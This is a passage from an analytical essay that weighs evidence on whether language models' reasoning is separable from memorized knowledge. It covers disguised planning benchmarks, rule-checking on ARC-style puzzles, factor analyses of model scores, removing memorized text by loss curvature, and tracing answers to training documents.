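To test the second part, his group built *PlanBench* (2022), which includes Blocksworld, a classic puzzle in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern, one block at a time. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with different names for the actions and objects, so that "stack" might become an unrelated verb. The solver receives the full rules in both versions. A planner, a program that searches systematically for a sequence of actions, does equally well on both because it doesn't use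 the meanings of the names.

Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) report in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* that the best ordinary language model solved 62.6% of the plain problems, but no such model reached 5% on the disguised ones. GPT-4 solved only 10% of the disguised problems even when the prompt explained how to translate the strange words back. This is strong evidence that those models relied on approximate retrieval, since a model that could translate the words and then plan should have recovered most of its score on the plain problems.

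OpenAI's o1, the first widely known reasoning model, broke the pattern in September 2024. o1-preview solved nearly all the plain problems and about half of the disguised ones. It still solved 37.3% with a new disguise made of random strings. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) found a similar gap in Logistics, a puzzle about transporting packages, where o1-preview solved 94% of the plain problems and 52% of the disguised ones.

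In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested later models on much harder problems. They generated 360 new tasks, some with hundreds of blocks, from eight puzzle domains. For the disguised version, they replaced every name with a random string. The table lists their results below those for Blocksworld, and its last column gives the disguised score as a share of the plain one.

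| Test | Model | Plain | Disguised | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | GPT-4 | 34.6% | 0.2% | under 1% |
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% | 1% |
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 54% |
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | DeepSeek-R1 | 97.0% | 42.6% | 44% |
| Eight domains, harder tasks | DeepSeek-R1 | 43.6% | 25.8% | 59% |
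| Eight domains, harder tasks | GPT-5 | 56.9% | 42.2% | 74% |
| Eight domains, harder tasks | Gemini 3 Pro | 64.7% | 56.4% | 87% |
| Eight domains, harder tasks | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.1% | 64.2% | 94% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 of the disguised tasks, and the strongest planner solved 234. Gemini needed much longer reasoning for the disguised tasks than for the plain ones, so the familiar words had shortened its reasoning even where they made little difference to its score.

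In its reasoning, Gemini regularly identified four of the eight disguised domains (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport) from their structure alone, but it never identified the other four. If recognition explained its success, it should have lost far more tasks in the domains it didn't recognize, but it lost a net seven in each group. This is probably the best evidence here that a model can plan without relying on familiar words or a familiar puzzle, although it may still have learned general planning methods in training.

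DeepSeek-R1 appears twice in the table. It kept 44% of its plain score on one test and 59% on the other, because the tests use different puzzles, prompts and disguises. Since the drop depends on the test as well as the model, it does not measure how much of a model's ability is memory.

Harder problems can also lower scores sharply without any disguise. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview plain Blocksworld problems with 6 to 20 blocks, its score fell from 97.8% to 23.6%, a bigger drop than the disguise had caused. Smaller models have trouble even with familiar words. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven open models with up to 27 billion weights on undisguised planning questions. Larger model size and longer reasoning improved answers about what an action would do, but barely improved answers about which situations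 were reachable at all.

A human comparison would help separate difficulty from memory. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) gives a preliminary human score of 78% on plain Blocksworld. The models' drop would be easier to interpret if we knew how much the same people's scores fall when the words stop making sense. Their scores would probably fall at least somewhat.

### How Kambhampati's view has changed

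In early 2024, Kambhampati saw no compelling reason to believe that language models reason at all. After o1 came out, his group described it as closer to an approximate reasoner. In *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025) explain how this change could happen. Developers have a model attempt many problems, check the answers automatically and train it on the attempts that succeeded. The model then tends to produce straight away what once required generating and testing candidates, which they call "compiling reasoning into retrieval". This is close to Cattell's idea that fluid ability produces crystallized habits, except that here an outside checker supplies part of the ability. They leave open whether the new models have moved beyond approximate retrieval.

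In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), he said his current hypothesis is that reasoning models do something between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He thinks the text a model produces before answering works like mumbling to jog one's memory. His group's supporting evidence is that replacing a model's correct intermediate steps with wrong or irrelevant ones did not hurt its performance on a formal reasoning task. This is a good reason not to treat the written steps as a record of how the model got its answer, but it is much weaker evidence that the model retrieved the answer, because a system can reason without describing its reasoning accurately.

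Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's well-known critique of reasoning models reflected a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. The magazine also notes that in May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Because the problem was open, the model had no stored solution to find. Kambhampati accepts results like this and suggests that such models combine steps they have learned.

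That may be true, but it is weaker than the original claim. The 2024 version of the approximate retrieval theory predicted that disguising the words would ruin performance. It did for the models of the time, but Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 6%. A model that retrieves general steps and combines them correctly on a new problem can still succeed when the words change, so disguising them no longer tests the theory very well. The remaining disagreement is partly about whether skilful use of learned methods counts as reasoning, which is the constitutive worry from the first section.

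### Checking which rule a solver used

A correct answer to a grid puzzle does not show which rule the solver used. Suppose the intended rule is to keep the tallest object, but in every example the tallest object also has the colour with the highest code number. A solver could get full marks by comparing code numbers without considering height.

Melanie Mitchell and colleagues published ConceptARC, a set of ARC-like puzzles, in 2023. In a 2025 study, Mitchell's group compared the rules that models and people stated for such puzzles, using both text and images. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) treat the results as a warning about scores. Models sometimes relied on unintended shortcuts, which makes a score too generous, and sometimes found a plausible rule but failed to carry it out, which makes a score too harsh.

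PotARCin, released in September 2026, tests whether a model can put a rule to other uses. After seeing the examples for an ARC puzzle, the model has to do five things:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows it
- invent a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from an output grid to a possible input

Beger and colleagues tested Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, mostly at low reasoning effort. On the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the models gave the right output grid for 63% to 89% but passed all five tests on 21% to 58%. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five on 1% to 8%. Kimi did worse than MiniMax on the standard task but passed all five tests almost twice as often, so the standard score doesn't measure everything the five tests do.

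However, much of the gap arises because each additional test is another chance to fail. A model with an 85% chance of passing each of five independent tests would pass all five only 44% of the time. To account for this, Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every test and compared five different tests with one test repeated five times. The different tests exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials and the repeated test in 20.2%. Using a rule in new ways is therefore harder than using it repeatedly in the same way, but on these puzzles most of the failures look like general unreliability.

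They also report that models often contradict a rule they have stated correctly. When a model had written a correct program but got another test wrong, its wrong answer matched the program's output only 21% of the time. Low agreement is expected here, because a correct program will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer, whether a model or a person gives it. Each test also began in a fresh session. A person can usually remember a rule from one question to the next, but the model had to infer it again from the examples and may have settled on a different one.

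This work also lacks a comparison with people. Beger and colleagues expect that someone who has really learned a rule could use it in all five ways. That is plausible, but they checked only that members of their own team could solve the new puzzles in the standard way. Many people who understood a puzzle could not write a correct program for it.

### Failures of perception

Models might also fail grid puzzles because of poor perception. A person immediately sees a red square inside a blue ring, but a language model usually receives the grid as rows of numbers and has to reconstruct the shapes. If it misreads the grid, its answer will be wrong even if its reasoning is sound.

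For matrix puzzles, at least, researchers can remove most of the perceptual work without changing the reasoning much. Webb and colleagues note that their digit matrices present the elements already separated, and that people made errors at very similar rates on the digit and picture versions. GPT-3's success on the digit version was therefore evidence about its ability to find rules, not about its perception.

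The effect of adding perceptual difficulty is harder to interpret. In *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?*, Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models matrix puzzles in symbolic form, then simulated uncertainty about what the symbols were. Scores fell from 86.6% to 17.0% for OpenAI's o3-mini and from 80.6% to 23.2% for DeepSeek-R1. But the harder version also had longer rules and a wider range of values, so the drop cannot be attributed to perceptual uncertainty alone.

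*Truly Assessing Fluid Intelligence of Large Language Models through Dynamic Reasoning Evaluation* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether showing models pictures of grid puzzles would improve their performance. The images helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. This would count against the objection if models read images as well as people do, but a model that reads both text grids and pictures badly would give the same result.

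PotARCin offers a better clue, which suggests that drawing the output correctly is not the main trouble. Models did worst when they only had to judge finished grids or describe the rule in code, and best when they had to work backwards to an input, which requires producing a grid. The scoring was stricter for the two hard tests, and all five tests required the model to read the examples, so perception could still have played a part. But the same models solved most of the public puzzles in the standard format, so they must have read many of those grids correctly, and perception is unlikely to explain all of their failures on the other tests.

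## Whether reasoning and knowledge come apart across tests, across subjects and inside a model

Psychologists usually separate abilities by giving many people many tests and looking at which scores rise and fall together. If people who are good at matrix puzzles are also good at number series, but only slightly better than average at vocabulary, the first two tests probably share an ability that vocabulary uses less. Factor analysis does this for dozens of tests at once by finding a few underlying quantities, called factors, that would account for most of the correlations between scores. Researchers have now tried both the tests and factor analysis on AI models.

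### A human test battery for machines

The standard classification of human abilities is Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which combines Cattell and Horn's work with a three-level model by the psychologist John Carroll. It has general ability at the top and broad abilities, including fluid reasoning and crystallized knowledge, below it. Each broad ability covers several narrow ones, such as induction. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a version with 16 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones.

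Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, turned this map into a test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They left out physical abilities such as touch and movement, and gave ten points to each of ten others. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
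|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

"On-the-spot reasoning" here means fluid intelligence. At face value, GPT-4 had plenty of crystallized knowledge but no fluid intelligence, and two years later GPT-5 had gained a lot of fluid intelligence but hardly any knowledge.

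The scores are too coarse to show that. GPT-4 could gain at most two more points for knowledge. The published scores are all whole numbers, so a zero can hide partial ability. GPT-4 scored zero for induction, yet it solved 81% of Lewis and Mitchell's digit matrices in their usual layout. The reasoning questions are also of familiar kinds, such as planning a trip to three cities or working out from a few clues who comes from Shanghai. Hendrycks and colleagues advise testers to reword questions in case a model has practised them. But, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, the battery measures how many domains a system covers and does not require it to transfer anything to new conditions. The battery therefore does not answer the measurement form of the inseparability objection, which is that nobody can state what a pretrained model already knew.

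The ten abilities may also not be the right ones, because CHC describes how scores vary among people, and models need not vary in the same way. GPT-5, for example, gets full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories, which in a person would suggest brain damage.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that humans are the only known example of general intelligence and that CHC is the best-tested account of it. They add that narrow tests reveal weaknesses that a strength could otherwise mask, as when a model that cannot store memories instead keeps a very long record of the conversation in its context window. This is a good argument for using CHC as a checklist, but it does not show that the listed abilities are separate inside a machine, or which of them matter most. Mo, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *CDT*, also adapted CHC to language models, but they removed the memory abilities as less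 important for a model and added others, such as breaking a problem into parts. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting the abilities equally, because a system that cannot remember anything can then make up the lost points with speed. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the total score can mislead and recommend reporting the full profile of scores.

### Factor analysis with models as the test-takers

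Researchers can look for a separate fluid ability in models' test scores. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. They expected a general factor and four narrower ones, for fluid reasoning, specialist knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematical knowledge.

The general factor was stronger than it is in people. Pairs of tests correlated at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human tests, and the factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, compared with 40% to 50% in people. Ilić and Gignac found only one narrower factor, which combined knowledge with reading, and they found no separate fluid factor.

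However, these tests were unlikely to reveal one, because none was a good measure of fluid intelligence, as Ilić and Gignac acknowledge. Two of the three tests they used to measure it were school mathematics tests. In the third, HellaSwag, the model picks the most likely continuation of a scene, such as what happens next when a dog is running away from a bath. The three tests also didn't form a distinct group, since HellaSwag scores correlated at about 0.85 with the knowledge tests but at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the two mathematics tests.

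Differences in developers' budgets are also likely to produce a strong general factor, whether or not the abilities are distinct. Suppose every model had two completely separate parts, one for facts and one for reasoning. A developer with more money would make both parts bigger and train both on more data. The two scores would then rise together across developers, and factor analysis would yield one dominant factor. Vocabulary and height correlate in the same way among children aged 4 to 14, because both increase with age. Researchers can control for this by comparing children of the same age. With models, they would have to hold size and training data fixed, or change one at a time.

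Ilić and Gignac could do only part of this. They found that the number of weights accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the general factor, but they lacked information about training data for most models. Many models are also modified copies of others. Ilić and Gignac cut their initial 3,862 models to 591, partly by comparing names, but models with quite different names can still derive from the same original.

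They leave open whether the factor is intelligence or "artificial achievement", expertise that comes from training and may not extend to new problems. Correlations alone cannot show which it is. For example, pupils' marks in history and chemistry would correlate whether the cause was quick learning or tutoring in both subjects.

In more recent data, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found an even larger common factor. Their paper, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, reports that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten current benchmarks. They then gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology: matrix puzzles, a search for tokens hidden in boxes, and the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the test-taker must notice from feedback that the sorting rule has changed.

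The combined score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. But the picture version of the matrix puzzles correlated at only 0.09 with that average and at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, which is roughly what we would expect if fluid ability were separate. However, the 0.87 comes from only six models, and the 0.09 comes from ten at most, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from moderately negative to strongly positive. The picture version also tests visual perception. Models generally did better with text than with pictures. People did the reverse, averaging 81% on the pictures and 43% on the multiple-choice text version, though the two averages come from different people and different puzzles.

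Card sorting shows how much a battery's result depends on its set-up. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5 at zero for adaptation, an ability they illustrate with card sorting. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models the full record of earlier moves, and found that the models did better on card sorting than on the other two tests and that more of them reached the human range on it.

Separate abilities with a common cause would produce a strong common factor, so finding one does not support the constitutive form of the inseparability objection, which holds that fluid performance is just learned skill at a higher level. It does strengthen the measurement form, because as long as model size and training data grow together, a model's rank on a reasoning test will partly reflect how much its developer spent on training.

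### Does model reasoning stop where knowledge stops?

*ARC Prize 2025* ties reasoning to knowledge more directly. Chollet and his co-authors argue that reasoning models can reliably automate a task when the pretraining data cover the subject well enough and the task gives feedback that a computer can verify. They credit the models with some fluid intelligence, enough to adapt to tasks slightly beyond what the models know, but write that human reasoning is "not similarly bound to knowledge".

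They cite models' strong results in 2025 on ARC-AGI-2, olympiad mathematics and competitive programming, which all meet both conditions. But these results show only that models succeed where the claim predicts they will. Two cases from 2026 are harder tests of the claim.

The first is the unit distance problem, an open question in mathematics that an OpenAI model solved in May. This success fits the claim if mathematical research, like olympiad mathematics, meets both conditions.

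But the model had no stored solution to find, so "coverage" can only mean coverage of methods and partial results. If that is enough to settle a famous open question, being bound to knowledge restricts a model much less than it sounds. *ARC Prize 2025* also described machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation as "firmly within the realm of science fiction". One solved problem does not refute that, because a solution does not show how efficiently the model reached it.

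The other case is ARC-AGI-3, where the best score rose from below 1% in March to 62.7% in September, even with the standard harness. A computer registers every completed level, so the feedback was exact throughout. On this account, only a change in coverage could explain the rise.

A defender of the claim could say that developers added the missing coverage between March and September, perhaps by training on similar games. That may be right, but outsiders do not know what the later models practised on, so the main evidence of coverage is the score it is supposed to explain. The reply also changes the meaning of coverage, because knowing the field was apparently enough for the unit distance problem, while the games would require practice on something very similar. Unless someone defines coverage before seeing the result, the claim can explain any success or failure.

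The half of the claim about humans is also doubtful, and *ARC Prize 2025* cites no evidence for it. Psychologists have known for decades that people reason better about familiar things. In Peter Wason's selection task, people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Most people get it wrong, but most got it right when Griggs and Cox (1982) used a rule about beer and the legal drinking age. People were also less accurate on Lewis and Mitchell's harder letter-string problems when the symbols were unfamiliar, and a mathematician needs years of study before attempting a famous open problem. People's success at the ARC-AGI-3 games suggests that they need far less preparation than models, but this is a difference of degree.

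If the coverage claim were strictly true, it would support the constitutive form of the objection, since reasoning that worked only when it could build on stored knowledge would hardly be a separate ability. These two cases do little to support that form. They better illustrate the measurement form, because interpreting either one requires knowing how much of the solution the model already had.

### Removing memorized text from a model

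Researchers can also deliberately damage a model and see which abilities survive, much as Hebb compared a patient's language and non-verbal scores after brain surgery.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found a way to do this without telling the method which passages the model had memorized. It works roughly as follows:

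1. Every weight change makes a model's predictions better or worse. For some patterns of change, even a small step makes them much worse. This sensitivity is called curvature.
2. A pattern that stores one passage matters a great deal for that passage and hardly at all for other text. Averaged over a large sample, its curvature is low.
3. A pattern that the model uses for many kinds of text matters a little almost everywhere, so its average curvature is high.
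4. Deleting the low-curvature patterns should therefore remove memorized passages and leave the shared machinery in place.

They measured curvature on about 20 million tokens and edited three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with 7 billion weights. The table gives the share of its original score that the edited model kept, as a range across several tests of each kind.

| Task | Share kept |
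|---|---|
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering factual questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The model could still read, understand and extract an answer when it was in the text it was given, so the edit had mainly damaged its access to stored facts. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% on questions about the chief executives of companies but barely changed on very common facts, such as a country's largest city.

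Surprisingly, the edit harmed arithmetic, which is usually thought of as reasoning. In one problem about sheep in three cities, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. One explanation is that the model had memorized sums. Merullo and colleagues add another, that it has precise machinery for arithmetic which few other tasks use. Average curvature would be low in either case, so it cannot distinguish the two.

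This is some of the best evidence that reasoning and recall depend on partly different weights. It would be stronger if another edit had destroyed logic while sparing recitation. Without that, recitation may just be more fragile, since one wrong word spoils an exact quotation, while a logical argument can still be correct if it is worded clumsily. The edit also affected more than recitation, because it made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

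The finding weakens the constitutive form of the objection, at least the version that says there is nothing separate to measure. It doesn't challenge the premise that reasoning is learned, because the logic that survived the edit also came from training. The edit also doesn't solve the measurement problem, since it removes much of the stored material without showing how much of any particular solution is left.

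### Tracing answers to the training data

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied which training documents influenced the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They asked each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. For each answer, they estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had made the model more or less likely to give it. Retraining the model without each document would take far too much computation, so they used influence functions, which approximate the effect mathematically.

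For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and 0%. Some documents in the sample contained answers to some of the mathematical steps, but they were not especially influential. The influential documents often showed how to do that kind of problem, for example with a formula or code for calculating a slope. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, whereas each factual question mostly depended on a different set of documents.

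Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models were applying learned procedures rather than retrieving answers. The main weakness is that 5 million documents are only a small sample of the training data, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside the sample. That seems unlikely for such simple problems, especially since the influential documents in the sample were so relevant.

The study is evidence against the crudest version of approximate retrieval, in which a model looks up the answer or pieces of it. But a procedure for calculating slopes is also crystallized knowledge, just as algebra is for the adult in Horn's hospital puzzle. Ruis and colleagues separated knowing facts from knowing methods, and both are crystallized. Their result therefore supports the premise of the constitutive form, that models learn their reasoning procedures from data. A test of fluid intelligence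 would need a problem whose method no document showed. The documents' influence followed shared patterns only among problems of the same type.

Arithmetic looks like a general procedure in one study and like memory in the other. The studies tested different models, but the sheep problem suggests how both could be right. A model may learn from many documents which operations to carry out but still depend on narrow, specialized weights to do so. Beckmann and Queloz recommend asking which mechanisms handle a given task, and here even a single sum seems to involve more than one.

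### A core with most of the knowledge removed

If methods and facts are partly separate, perhaps developers could keep the methods and discard most of the facts. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has proposed a model like this, which he calls a "cognitive core". In June 2025 he described it as a model of a few billion weights that gives up encyclopedic knowledge for capability. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that October, he argued that models remember too much and that this may hold them back, because they rely on what they have seen. A cognitive core would look up facts when it needed them. Karpathy would still keep some knowledge in the model, since one that had to look up every basic fact could hardly reason.

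Merullo and colleagues' results make the proposal more plausible, and the researchers suggest that models trained to specialize in reasoning might be smaller. But the edit that removed memorized text also removed some arithmetic ability, which is one drawback. The small ARC solvers need no internet text, but they solve only one kind of puzzle.

*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) starts from the view that ordinary pretraining entangles knowledge with reasoning, so it first trains models on abstract, structured data. This improves what the models later learn from normal text, code and mathematics. A model can therefore acquire some useful procedures before it has any facts to apply them to, which is further evidence against the strict view that reasoning and knowledge are inseparable.

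A working core would help most with the measurement form of the objection. If its developers knew it had never been trained on chemistry, they could give it a textbook and measure how quickly it learned, with much less doubt about its prior knowledge. They would still have to decide how much of its general method to count as prior knowledge. If every attempt to remove the facts also ruined the reasoning, that would be the best evidence yet for the constitutive form.
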